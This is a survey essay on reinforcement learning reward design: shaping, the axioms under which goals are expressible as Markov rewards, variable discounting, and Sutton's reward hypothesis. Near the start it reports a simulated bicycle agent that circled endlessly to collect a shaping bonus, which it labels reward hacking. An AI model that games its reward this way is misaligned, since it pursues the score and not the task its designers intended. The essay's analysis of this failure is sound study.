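Designers were giving agents extra rewards long before anyone formulated the optimal-reward problem. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Sorg recounts that they added a small bonus for travelling in the right direction but no matching penalty for travelling in the wrong one, so the bicycle went in circles and did not reach the goal.

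Suppose the bonus is 0.01 for each step towards the goal, and a circle takes 100 steps, half of them towards it. Each lap then earns 0.5 and returns the bicycle to where it started, so it can repeat the lap for more reward. Any person would have understood what the designers wanted, but the bonus did not express it. This is reward hacking without tampering, since the bicycle did not interfere with how its reward was calculated. The fault was in the bonus, because a reward for reaching the goal would still have described the task correctly.

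The method of Ng, Harada and Russell, known as potential-based shaping, avoids this problem. It is the method that cancelled the chess program's bonus for capturing a queen. The cancellation works for any potential $\phi$ because the bonuses over a whole life add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left[ \gamma \phi(s_{k+1}) - \phi(s_k) \right] = -\phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state after the first appears twice in this sum, added at one step and subtracted at the next with the same weight, so the two terms cancel. Only the potential of the starting state $s_0$ remains, which the agent's actions cannot affect. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy does not change.

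For the bicycle, the potential could be higher the closer it is to the goal. Riding towards the goal would then earn a bonus, and riding away would incur a penalty. If the potential is zero once the ride is over, these bonuses and penalties would add up to the same total, $-\phi(s_0)$, for a bicycle that circled forever as for one that rode straight to the goal. Only the second would also earn the reward for arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that a bonus of any other form will change the best behaviour in at least some environments.

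Their theorem guarantees that the designer's hints don't change which policy is best, but a limited agent may never find that policy. Singh and colleagues argue that shaping could not have helped the bird in the corridors, because the bird was already following the best plan according to its faulty model. It needed a reward that permanently changed which plan counted as best. A designer who makes such a change loses the theorem's guarantee and has to check the results against the original objective.

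### Inferring the reward from behaviour

In 2000 Ng and Russell introduced some of the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. They still defended the usual view of reward, although researchers who start from behaviour might be expected to treat it as fundamental and the reward as a convenient summary. They described the whole field of reinforcement learning as resting on the assumption that a reward function defines a task more succinctly and robustly than a policy does, and in a form that transfers better to new situations.

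The can robot shows why this is plausible. A policy of turning left at the printer is useless in a different office, but a reward of +1 for each can collected still describes the task. This is a good argument for stating a task as a reward, but it doesn't solve the problem Sutton and Barto point out, that many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal.

Given enough time, the agent that needed food and water should learn much the same route whether or not its reward penalizes thirst, because it cannot eat while it is thirsty. It is therefore hard to tell from the route which reward the agent had. An observer also has to assume something about how the agent turns reward into behaviour. In the case of the bird in the corridors, an observer might correctly infer that its reward favours places it has not visited lately, and still be wrong to conclude that the designer wanted the bird to travel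 widely.

### The organism around the agent

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning shows an arrow carrying reward from a box labelled environment to a box labelled agent. Singh and colleagues call this view "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate it to animals. A reader naturally takes the agent to be the animal and the environment to be the world around it, and concludes that reward comes from outside the body.

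In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) redraws the agent-environment diagram by dividing the environment in two. The external environment is the world around the organism. The internal environment is everything inside the organism except the part that learns from reward, which Barto calls the agent. When a bird sees a worm, its senses pass information to the internal environment. A component there, which Barto calls the critic, produces a reward signal that may depend on how hungry the bird is. The agent learns from this signal and sends back decisions, which the muscles turn into movements. Every reward signal therefore originates inside the organism but outside the agent.

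Barto uses this picture to correct two misunderstandings about motivation. One is that a reward is an object, such as a worm. The reward numbers in reinforcement learning correspond to signals that neurons produce. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz distinguishes these signals from rewards, his term for objects and events that make an animal come back for more. The other is that a reinforcement learning agent can have only extrinsic motivation because its reward arrives through a separate input. In Barto's picture, a memory or a surprise can produce a reward signal just as a meal can.

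The organism's internal state can also change its behaviour without new learning. Barto describes an experiment in which rats learned to run down an alley for food while hungry. When they were tested well fed, they immediately ran more slowly, before they could have learned that the food was now worth less to them. Barto acknowledges that the usual framework leaves out much of what psychologists study as motivation, because it takes the reward signal as given.

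The textbook defines the boundary as the limit of the agent's control, not the surface of its body, which answers the complaint about the diagram. Singh and colleagues accept this definition and cite the 1998 edition in support of their criticism, so Barto's two positions are consistent. The diagram misleads people who don't have its definition of the boundary in mind, and the mistake is easy to make because "agent" ordinarily means a whole person or animal.

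The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has argued that reward should be computed inside the agent. Barto's diagram already puts it there if the agent is the whole robot. If the agent is only the learning component, the proposal conflicts with the textbook's convention when that component can set the reward at will. The reward would then no longer define a task for it.

Sorg points out that, in practice, the world rarely contains a critic that sends a robot suitable rewards, so the designer has to build one along with the motors and sensors. The designer chooses the reward rule, the robot's hardware or software computes the reward, and the learning component receives it.

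### Where would a mind get its reward?

An animal has no designer, unless evolution counts as one. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), the Oxford psychologists Juechems and Summerfield describe what they call the reward paradox. Nothing in nature awards points for an action as a video game does, and animals have no obvious channel for reward apart from their ordinary senses. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, so they write that its value "must be inferred by the agent, not conferred by the world".

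They consider the reply that hunger belongs to the agent's environment, but find it harder to accept for other influences on value. A hamburger may be worth less to somebody who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian, and it seems odd to call moods and moral attitudes part of the environment. It is less odd by the textbook's test of control, since few people can change their moods or convictions at will. But if a person's hunger, moods and convictions all belong to the environment, the remaining agent is very unlike a person, and its goal may differ from the person's.

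Juechems and Summerfield propose that people and animals represent both their current state and a set of desired states, or setpoints, and try to close the gap. Reward is then the amount by which an action reduces the distance:

$$r = \lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert - \lVert \theta^* - \theta' \rVert$$

Here $\theta$ is the current state, $\theta'$ the state after the action and $\theta^*$ the setpoint. Suppose an animal is three units short of food and four units short of water, a distance of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ from the setpoint. A unit of water reduces the distance to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while a unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, a reward of 0.53. Whether a drink is rewarding or unpleasant depends on the animal's state. If the animal has all the water it needs but is still three units short of food, another unit of water increases the distance from 3 to about 3.16, a reward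 of −0.16.

Juechems and Summerfield revive Hull's theory of drive reduction, with its emphasis on equilibrium, which Klopf had rejected in favour of maximization. They extend it to goals such as financial stability and professional status. They move the source of reward into the agent, but a learning algorithm could still maximize the numbers that their formula produces. The difficulty is explaining where the setpoints come from, especially those that people acquire during their lives.

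In *Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Julia Haas notes that external reward poses no problem for machines, because a researcher designs it to communicate what the machine should achieve. For living things, Haas assumes only that minds unconsciously assign rewards to what they sense, and takes no position on how.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) starts from goals instead of rewards. It defines a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. The goal also determines which differences the agent needs to notice. For somebody who only wants to reach the park, six routes are equivalent. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes fall into two groups, those that pass the café and those that don't. In the usual framework, a designer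 specifies the states and the rewards separately, whereas Amir and colleagues derive both the states and their values from the goal.

They admit that this raises the question of how an agent chooses its goals. If its goals determine what it values, it cannot use those values to choose the goals without circular reasoning, and adding higher-level preferences only moves the problem up a level. They suggest that an agent should favour goals it has the capacity to pursue. In the opening of a chess game, for example, developing one's pieces is a more useful goal than checkmate, because nobody can plan that far ahead. Sutton and Barto warned against rewarding a chess program for anything except winning, but Sorg's experiments also suggest that a limited player may need a nearer goal. Capacity can explain why a player adopts a manageable goal on the way to winning, but not why anyone wants to win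 at chess or wants coffee.

Singh and colleagues avoid the circle because their explanation ends with fitness, which animals don't have to want. Their evolutionary account works best for rewards that are present from birth. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, slides for a talk at Amherst, de Font-Reaulx (2026) objects that if people ultimately pursue only innate signals, such as those from food and sex, then science and love are merely ways of getting more of them. Treating acquired goals as the source of reward avoids that conclusion but brings back the circle, because learning a new goal seems to require an earlier goal to guide the learning.

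De Font-Reaulx proposes instead that a reward signal is evidence about what is valuable, much as a signal from the eye is evidence about distance. A mind uses the signal to update its estimates, but tries to maximize the underlying quantity, which de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without tasting it. Like Sorg, de Font-Reaulx separates the signal that guides learning from the standard of success, but places both within a single mind.

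Ordinary learning algorithms arrive at the right values if the signal is correct on average, but not if it responds to sugar when basic value is healthy eating. Sorg's designer can check for this kind of error by counting fish and worms. A mind can't measure basic value separately, so it can correct a misleading signal only by comparing it with other evidence, such as the number on the doughnut's label.

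## Can every goal be written as a single reward number?

A designer who has given a robot a misleading reward can usually write a better one. The expressive claim is that a suitable reward exists for every goal. To test this claim, researchers have had to decide what counts as a goal and what a reward may depend on. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences and work out exactly which preferences a reward can reproduce. Several ordinary-sounding goals can be written as a reward only if the robot has a better memory, and for others no reward works, however much the robot remembers.

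### Four conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues begin with histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because outcomes are uncertain, a goal has to rank gambles over histories as well as the histories themselves. An office manager might have to compare a day with four cans for certain to a day with an even chance of ten cans or none. The environment determines which gambles are available but not how they are ranked. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the manager always likes its gamble at least as much as the other's.

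Von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions for such preferences are four axioms:

- *Completeness*: the manager can compare any two gambles. She may be indifferent between them, but she always has a view.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however someone has weighted the coin.
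- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some weighted coin toss between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each history can be assigned a utility so that the manager always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The standard proof finds these utilities by comparing each day with gambles between the best day, which has a utility of 1, and the worst, which has a utility of 0. If the manager is indifferent between a sure day of four cans and a 60% chance of the best day (with a 40% chance of the worst), the four-can day has a utility of 0.6. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility and adding 5 would not change any preference.

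### A reward with a complete memory

These four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for each step can then be the increase in utility that the step brings, as in the earlier example of a robot whose cans stop counting after the tenth. If $h_k$ is the history after $k$ steps, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[ u(h_k) - u(h_{k-1}) \right] = u(h_n) - u(h_0)$$

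When the rewards are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. The total reward therefore equals the utility of the whole history plus a constant, so maximizing one maximizes the other.

The reverse also holds. Any reward, even one that depends on the entire past, ranks gambles by the expected value of a number, and any such ranking satisfies all four axioms. A goal that violates one of them therefore cannot be written as a reward, however much memory the robot has.

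Most learning algorithms, though, need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Such a reward can express fewer goals than one that can also depend on earlier steps.

### The condition for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues add one axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let $t$ be a single step, and let $A$ and $B$ be two gambles about what happens next. Write $t \cdot A$ for the step followed by $A$. The axiom uses a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. With a coin that lands heads with probability $p = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$, it requires that

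$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A$$

where ∼ means that the manager is indifferent. If $\gamma(t)$ is 1, both sides are fair coin tosses between the two futures. On the left the extra step delays $A$, and on the right it delays $B$. The manager must not mind which one it delays, even if she much prefers $A$.

The general case is easier to understand in terms of utility, where the axiom becomes

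$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\left[ u(A) - u(B) \right]$$

Adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it must shrink every such difference by the same factor.

Bowling and colleagues then prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms exactly when it has a utility that obeys

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every step $t$ and every history $h$ that follows it. To get this from the axiom, let $B$ be the empty history, with utility 0. The equation for differences becomes $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(A)$, and $u(t)$ is the reward for the step. They have also formalized the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

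The result is the usual return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. A factor of 1 everywhere gives a plain sum, a constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode. The preferences determine the discount factor, so the engineer cannot set it for convenience. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers it by comparing the value of taking a step once with the value of taking it twice. If two cans in a row are worth 1.9 times as much as one, the discount factor for collecting a can is 0.9.

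The goal of collecting up to ten cans violates this axiom. One can is worth 1 more than none. If the agent collects another can first, the comparison is between two cans and one, and the difference is still 1, so the factor for collecting a can would have to be 1. Ten cans are also worth 1 more than nine. But if the agent collects another can first, the comparison is between eleven cans and ten, which are worth the same, so the same factor would have to be 0.

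Including the day's count in the state solves this, because the eleventh can may then earn a different reward from the first. The robot does not have to keep the count itself. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where a designer observes more than the agent does and sends it the reward, so a counter on the bin could send 1 for each of the first ten cans and 0 afterwards.

### One job in each room

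Bowling and colleagues built on the work of Abel, Dabney and colleagues, who found small tasks that no Markov reward can express (*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, 2021). The 2021 paper covers three kinds of task, which Abel later taught at Edinburgh: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. A ranking of trajectories could express, for example, the instruction to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty.

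Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a print room, and in each room it can either collect cans or water the plants. The designer wants it to do a different job in each room, so two policies are acceptable: collecting cans in the kitchen and watering plants in the print room, or the other way round. The other two policies, doing the same job in both rooms, are not.

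With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the kitchen, the kitchen visits have a combined weight of about 5.26 and the print room visits about 4.74. The value of a policy is 5.26 times its reward in the kitchen plus 4.74 times its reward in the print room. Write C for cans and P for plants, with the kitchen first. Adding the values of the two acceptable policies uses each of the four possible rewards once, and so does adding the values of the other two, so

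$$V_{CP} + V_{PC} = V_{CC} + V_{PP}$$

So the acceptable policies, CP and PC, cannot both be worth more than both CC and PP. If CP and PC are both optimal, CC and PP must be optimal too. A different discount factor changes the weights, but the equation still holds. Abel and colleagues found that changing how actions lead from state to state does not solve the problem either.

Whether a reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. Suppose the designer sets a less demanding task, in which the robot only has to collect cans in at least one room, so that PP is the only unacceptable policy. A reward of 1 for collecting cans in either room gives CC a value of 10, CP 5.26, PC 4.74 and PP 0, which separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable one. But if the designer requires all three acceptable policies to have the same value, then by the same equation PP must have that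 value too.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure in the two-room task to temporal γ-indifference, because which job is better in the print room depends on what the robot did in the kitchen. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) attributes it to independence. Both diagnoses can be right, because the first concerns preferences over histories and the second concerns preferences over policies. A designer who ranks histories can assign a utility of 1 to those in which the robot does a different job in each room and 0 to the rest, which satisfies independence. Miura represents a policy by how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, so a single coin toss between CP and PC is identical to one between CC and PP. Anyone who prefers the acceptable policies, CP and PC, but treats those two tosses as equal violates independence.

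Letting the robot remember its last job fixes the problem. A reward of 1 for each job that differs from the previous one then gives both acceptable policies a return of 9 and the other two a return of 0. Designers can also use a reward machine, which tracks relevant past events with a few internal states and sets the reward accordingly. Another option is linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "eventually" and "always". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a ranking of policies in a two-state environment that reward machines and temporal logic can express but Markov reward cannot. However, Markov reward can express some other rankings that temporal logic cannot.

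Abel and colleagues' other counterexample concerns a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose the robot's action in the kitchen keeps it there forever, but the designer still cares what it would do in the print room. Two policies that differ only in the print room produce the same behaviour, so they have the same return. Bowling and colleagues assume that policies with identical histories are equally good, which rules out this goal without using any of the five axioms. A larger memory would not help, because the robot has nothing relevant to remember. The restriction matters little unless somebody might move the robot to the print room.

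### How common are tasks like these?

To find out whether these examples were rare, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, by default with four states and three actions, and random sets of acceptable policies, normally with two policies in each. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment and how much the acceptable policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 sets and used an algorithm to check whether any reward could express each one.

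In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed as a reward. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more different from one another. It was also lower when the acceptable policies all had to be exactly optimal than when they only had to beat the rest. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they used.

Their proof suggests why failures should be common. If a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, you can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. In the two-room task, CP and PC differ in both rooms, so changing one room at a time leads through CC or PP, which are outside the set. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and only about 10% of randomly chosen pairs differ in just one state.

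The experiments show that the two-room task is not an isolated case, but they cannot show how often reward fails in practice, because designers do not choose acceptable policies at random. A sensible set would probably contain similar policies, and the experiments suggest that such sets are easier to express with a reward.

Abel and colleagues also tested what happens when a suitable reward does exist. They used a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, in which 35% of moves slip sideways. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, these policies steer at right angles to the intended direction and rely on a slip to make progress. With a reward that the algorithm constructed for these policies, Q-learning quickly learned to follow one of them. With the usual rewards of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it settled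 on slightly different behaviour. The algorithm needs the acceptable policies and a full description of the environment in advance, so it is not much help to a designer who doesn't yet know what good behaviour looks like.

The constructed reward may also fail in a different environment. Abel and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must take action 1 in one room and action 2 in the other. In one environment, doing this keeps the agent in the first room, so that room needs the higher reward. In another environment, the actions have the opposite effects, so the second room needs the higher reward. A reward based only on the state can therefore express the task in either environment, but no single reward of this kind works in both. This qualifies Ng and Russell's argument that rewards transfer well to new situations. A reward for an outcome may do so, but one fitted to a list of acceptable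 actions may not.

### When a fixed discount factor reverses a preference

Markov reward can also fail to express a goal because the discount factor is the same at every step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes an agent walking forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, staying on the middle path 0 and staying on the low path 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb up.

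| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| From the high path, jump to the middle and then to the low path | 70 |
| Take one more step on the high path, then do the same | 60 |
| From the middle path, jump to the low path | 80 |
| Take one more step on the middle path, then do the same | 70 |

If the discount factor is a constant $\gamma$, a step along the high path must have a reward of $60 - 70\gamma$, and a step along the middle path a reward of $70 - 80\gamma$. The middle path's reward is larger by $10 - 10\gamma$, which is positive for any discount factor below 1. Walking the middle path forever therefore has a higher value than walking the high path forever, which reverses the intended order. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking the middle path forever has a value of −20 instead of 0, and walking the high path forever has a value of −30 instead of 50.

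The preferences satisfy all the axioms of Bowling and colleagues, and the problem is the fixed discount factor. The utilities fit if a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875. An engineer could instead send the agent rewards already multiplied by the earlier discount factors. But the reward for a step would then depend on the route so far, so the state would have to include those factors.

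Pitis derives variable discounting from the four classical axioms and three more. The added axioms require that plans leading to the same behaviour be equally good, that a preference between plans stay the same just before and just after an action, and that events in the very distant future make almost no difference. The resulting discount factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. Bowling and colleagues do not allow a factor above 1.

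In favour of fixed discounting, Pitis also proves that for any fixed discount factor below 1, some reward makes the best policy optimal and gives it the correct value. On the cliff, jumping down immediately remains the best plan from either upper path, and only the inferior plans can be ranked in the wrong order.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, shows that if past events never change how someone ranks future ones, each step needs both a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. Suppose the robot passes through a damp storeroom, and rust halves the value of every can it collects afterwards. More cans are still better than fewer, so the ranking of futures is unchanged, but a plain sum of rewards gives the wrong value. The designer can restore the plain sum by recording in the state whether the robot has been in the storeroom.

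Without that addition to the state, a plain sum requires a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, it means the discount factor is always 1. An even stronger condition is that only the starting and final states matter, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not diving or figure skating. Utility is then the difference between two potentials, the same form that Ng, Harada and Russell used for safe bonuses.

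### Goals that a larger state cannot repair

The office manager who has no exchange rate between cans and quiet violates completeness. Having no view is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between a quiet day with four cans and a noisy day with eight, a ninth can would make her prefer the noisy day. Since she has no view, the extra can might not give her one. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether people can compare virtues such as justice and mercy. A designer can still choose a reward that agrees with every comparison the manager can make, but that reward will also decide the comparisons she can't make.

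Continuity fails when one concern takes absolute priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of a particular disaster, however small, is worse than any safe gamble. No finite penalty has this effect. With a penalty of 1,000,000 for injuring somebody, a robot would accept a one-in-two-million risk of injury to collect one more can, because the expected penalty is only 0.5.

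Preferences that satisfy the other three classical axioms but not continuity need a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order. It considers the second number only if the first numbers are tied, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. Two numbers are enough in the safety case. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the best policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward.

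The failure is less serious when there are finitely many policies to compare in one environment, because a large enough penalty then ranks them correctly. If any two policies with different risks differ by at least one in a thousand, and their expected totals differ by at most 20 cans, any penalty above 20,000 is enough. Absolute priority can also be a bad goal. Few actions are completely free of risk, so the robot would mostly ignore cans and minimize tiny dangers, like Russell and Norvig's car that never leaves the garage.

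A limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose the manager wants as many cans as possible, provided that the robot causes at most one interruption a day on average:

| Plan | Expected cans | Expected interruptions | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Noisy | 10 | 2 | No |
| Coin toss between careful and staying parked | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between noisy and staying parked | 5 | 1 | Yes |

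The manager prefers the careful plan to the noisy one. But when each plan is mixed with an even chance that the robot stays parked, collecting no cans and causing no interruptions, she prefers the noisy mixture. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained Markov decision processes, a standard model for problems with such limits, can violate both independence and continuity. Having the robot remember the day's interruptions does not help, because the limit applies to an average over possible days. If the manager instead gave no credit for any day with two or more interruptions, the goal would satisfy the classical axioms, and a robot that counted interruptions could have a suitable reward.

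Miura proves that, for any set of acceptable policies, a designer can find several rewards, with a minimum total for each, that only those policies satisfy. This holds provided that each policy takes a definite action in each state and that no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. In the two-room task, watering plants earns 1 on one scale and −1 on another, and the robot must score at least 2 on the first and at least −8 on the second, so its total for watering must be between 2 and 8. The policies' totals are 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10, so only the two acceptable ones pass. The proof doesn't cover policies that act at random. A robot that tossed a coin in each room to choose its job would have an expected total of 5 and pass, although it would often do the same job in both rooms.

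### Risk, and what an agent could have done

Making the first can worth more than the tenth can discourage empty days, but other attitudes to risk are harder to express. Bowling and colleagues consider a goal that subtracts a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely the total reward spreads around its average, from the average total. For example, an agent might receive 0 or 1 with equal probability, then choose another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the penalty is more than 2 times the variance, the second plan is better, but the agent must remember the first number to follow it.

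Bowling and colleagues say that temporal γ-indifference fails here and that a larger state solves the problem. With a larger state, some reward does make the right plan optimal, but the full ranking also violates independence, which requires two options to keep their order when each is mixed with the same third option. With a penalty of 3 times the variance, a sure can scores 1 and an even chance of one or two cans scores 0.75. Mixing each evenly with a sure two cans gives scores of 0.75 and about 1.19, so the order reverses. This may count against the goal more than against reward, since the goal ranks a sure can above a gamble that never yields less.

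In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied three classes of goals: those with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and modal goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. They found that scalar Markov rewards cannot express most of the goals in each class. "Always remain able to get home" is a modal goal. Two robots may have identical histories even though a door has locked behind only one of them, so a ranking of histories cannot distinguish them. In a known office, a designer could work out which rooms the robot can still get home from and penalize the others. But that reward could become wrong if somebody moved a wall, even though the goal had not changed.

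| Goal | What fails | Does a larger state help? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first ten cans count | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if it includes the count |
| A different job in each room | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if it includes the last job |
| A particular action in a room the robot never enters | The assumption that identical histories are equally good | No |
| Pitis's ranking of cliff paths | The fixed discount factor | Yes, but a variable discount is simpler |
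| Cans and quiet, with no exchange rate | Completeness | No |
| Safety before everything else | Continuity | No |
| A limit on average interruptions | Independence and sometimes continuity | No |
| A high average with low variance | Temporal γ-indifference and independence | For the best policy, but not the full ranking |
| Always being able to get home | The assumption that goals rank histories | Only in a known environment |

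### Reward as a notation for goals

These results changed how some researchers describe the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan, lists it with two other habits of the field: modeling environments more carefully than agents, and treating learning as finding a solution rather than as continual adaptation. The paper recommends abandoning those two but only qualifying the reward hypothesis, because the conditions under which it holds are now known. In 2025, Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon re-examined all three dogmas from an evolutionary perspective and used biological fitness as an analogy in the dispute over single and multiple objectives. Fitness can be a single number even though an animal has to balance food, safety and rest to achieve it. But as in Singh and colleagues' experiments, the score used to judge an animal's life need not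 be the signal it learns from.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation. In linguistics, syntax is the form of an expression and semantics is its meaning. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that a reward function gets its meaning from the preferences over policies it represents. Two different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing if they represent the same preferences, just as an active sentence and its passive version can. Potential-based shaping is one way to change a reward function without changing which behaviour is best.

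Sutton and Barto's textbook starts with a reward signal that defines the goal of a problem, whereas Abel and Ho start with preferences and ask which notation suits them. They compare notations by what each can express and how easily a computer can work with it. They list constrained, lexicographic and risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than Markov reward. But Markov reward works with dynamic programming, a great advantage that may explain its popularity better than any argument that it can express every goal.

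They also overstate the 2021 result. In their informal version, every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. The original theorem proves only that some environments do. An environment with one state and two actions is a counterexample to the stronger version, because a designer can reward one action more than the other or reward both equally.

### Did "well thought of" ever mean "exactly represented"?

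Sutton's hypothesis is that goals can be "well thought of" as reward maximization. Bowling and colleagues interpret this strictly, requiring every goal to have a reward and a discount function that together rank every pair of policies as the goal does. A defender could reply that "well thought of" doesn't require an exact representation, and that a reward is good enough if maximizing it leads to the right behaviour.

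A good engineer might reasonably be satisfied with this looser reading, and many of the counterexamples are no longer convincing under it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's reward of +1 for the right action and −1 for any other can express any single policy that takes a definite action in each state. In the two-room task, a designer who doesn't mind which room gets which job could pick one of the acceptable policies and reward it. Pitis's theorem likewise preserves the best plan on the cliff.

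A reward that gives +1 for each correct action already specifies what the agent should do. Bowling and colleagues object that if a goal is nothing more than a policy, the agent has little left to work out. Counting any policy as a goal also makes the reward hypothesis very hard to refute, since almost any behaviour maximizes some reward.

It also ignores the order of imperfect policies, which are often a designer's only options. Suppose training on the cliff produces two robots that never learn to jump, one on the high path and one on the middle path. A designer who compares their returns with a fixed discount factor of 0.9 will keep the robot on the middle path, although by her own standard that robot is worth 0 and the one on the high path is worth 50.

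## How did a way of posing problems become a theory of intelligence?

Sutton treats the reward hypothesis as more than a claim about how to write goals down. In 2021 he told the psychologist Stephen Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent, "almost by definition". Their conversation, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), contains an argument with two premises:

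1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.
2. Every goal amounts to maximizing expected cumulative reward.

If both are true, intelligence is the computational part of the ability to maximize reward, and artificial intelligence requires only a general solution to the reinforcement learning problem, one that works for any reward in any environment.

### Which premise bears the weight?

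The first premise comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. The word "computational" excludes other things that help an agent reach its goals, such as a longer arm, which would let the can robot collect more cans without making it more intelligent. *On the definition of intelligence* (2020) quotes a 2007 article in which McCarthy admitted that researchers could not yet characterize in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

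His definition also leaves open what a goal is. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, titled *Rich Sutton*, Sutton addressed this in a 2016 essay by asking whether a thermostat that keeps a room warm is trying to do so. He borrowed an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and proposed that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. On this view, an observer can say a machine has the goal of maximizing reward even if nothing inside it represents reward, so the argument doesn't depend on the motivational claim.

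The argument depends mostly on the reward hypothesis. McCarthy's definition is a decision about how to use a word, and it mentions neither reward nor learning. Only the reward hypothesis connects it to reinforcement learning, and that hypothesis has known exceptions. These exceptions weaken the argument only somewhat, because a machine that could maximize any reward in any environment would be extraordinarily capable, even if no reward could express the office manager's limit on average interruptions.

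The conclusion is about general intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already tried to measure by scoring an agent's rewards across many environments. A can-collecting robot that always searches earns the highest possible return in an office modeled as a single state, but nobody would call it intelligent. So the two premises give a designer no reason to expect that training one agent on one reward will produce general intelligence.

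### One reward in a rich world

*Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, hypothesizes that all the abilities people associate with intelligence can be understood as serving to maximize an agent's reward. Researchers had often given each ability its own objective, such as labelling objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. The paper instead gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is satiation. To avoid hunger, the squirrel needs perception to recognize good nuts, motor control to handle them, planning to choose where to store them, memory to find them again, and social intelligence to bluff other animals that might steal them.

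The second example is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, perhaps judged by occasional human inspection. It must tell clean utensils from dirty ones, predict mess from conversation, and encourage young children to make less.

"Reward is enough" argues that in a sufficiently complex world, no agent could collect much reward without abilities such as perception and language, so any agent that does must have them. On this view, the choice of reward matters surprisingly little. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble could lead an agent to study tides, invent tools and build a pebble-collecting corporation. The paper also argues that a single goal explains more than a list of separate ones. An objective for classifying crocodiles specifies what an ability does, while the goal of staying alive explains why an animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs.

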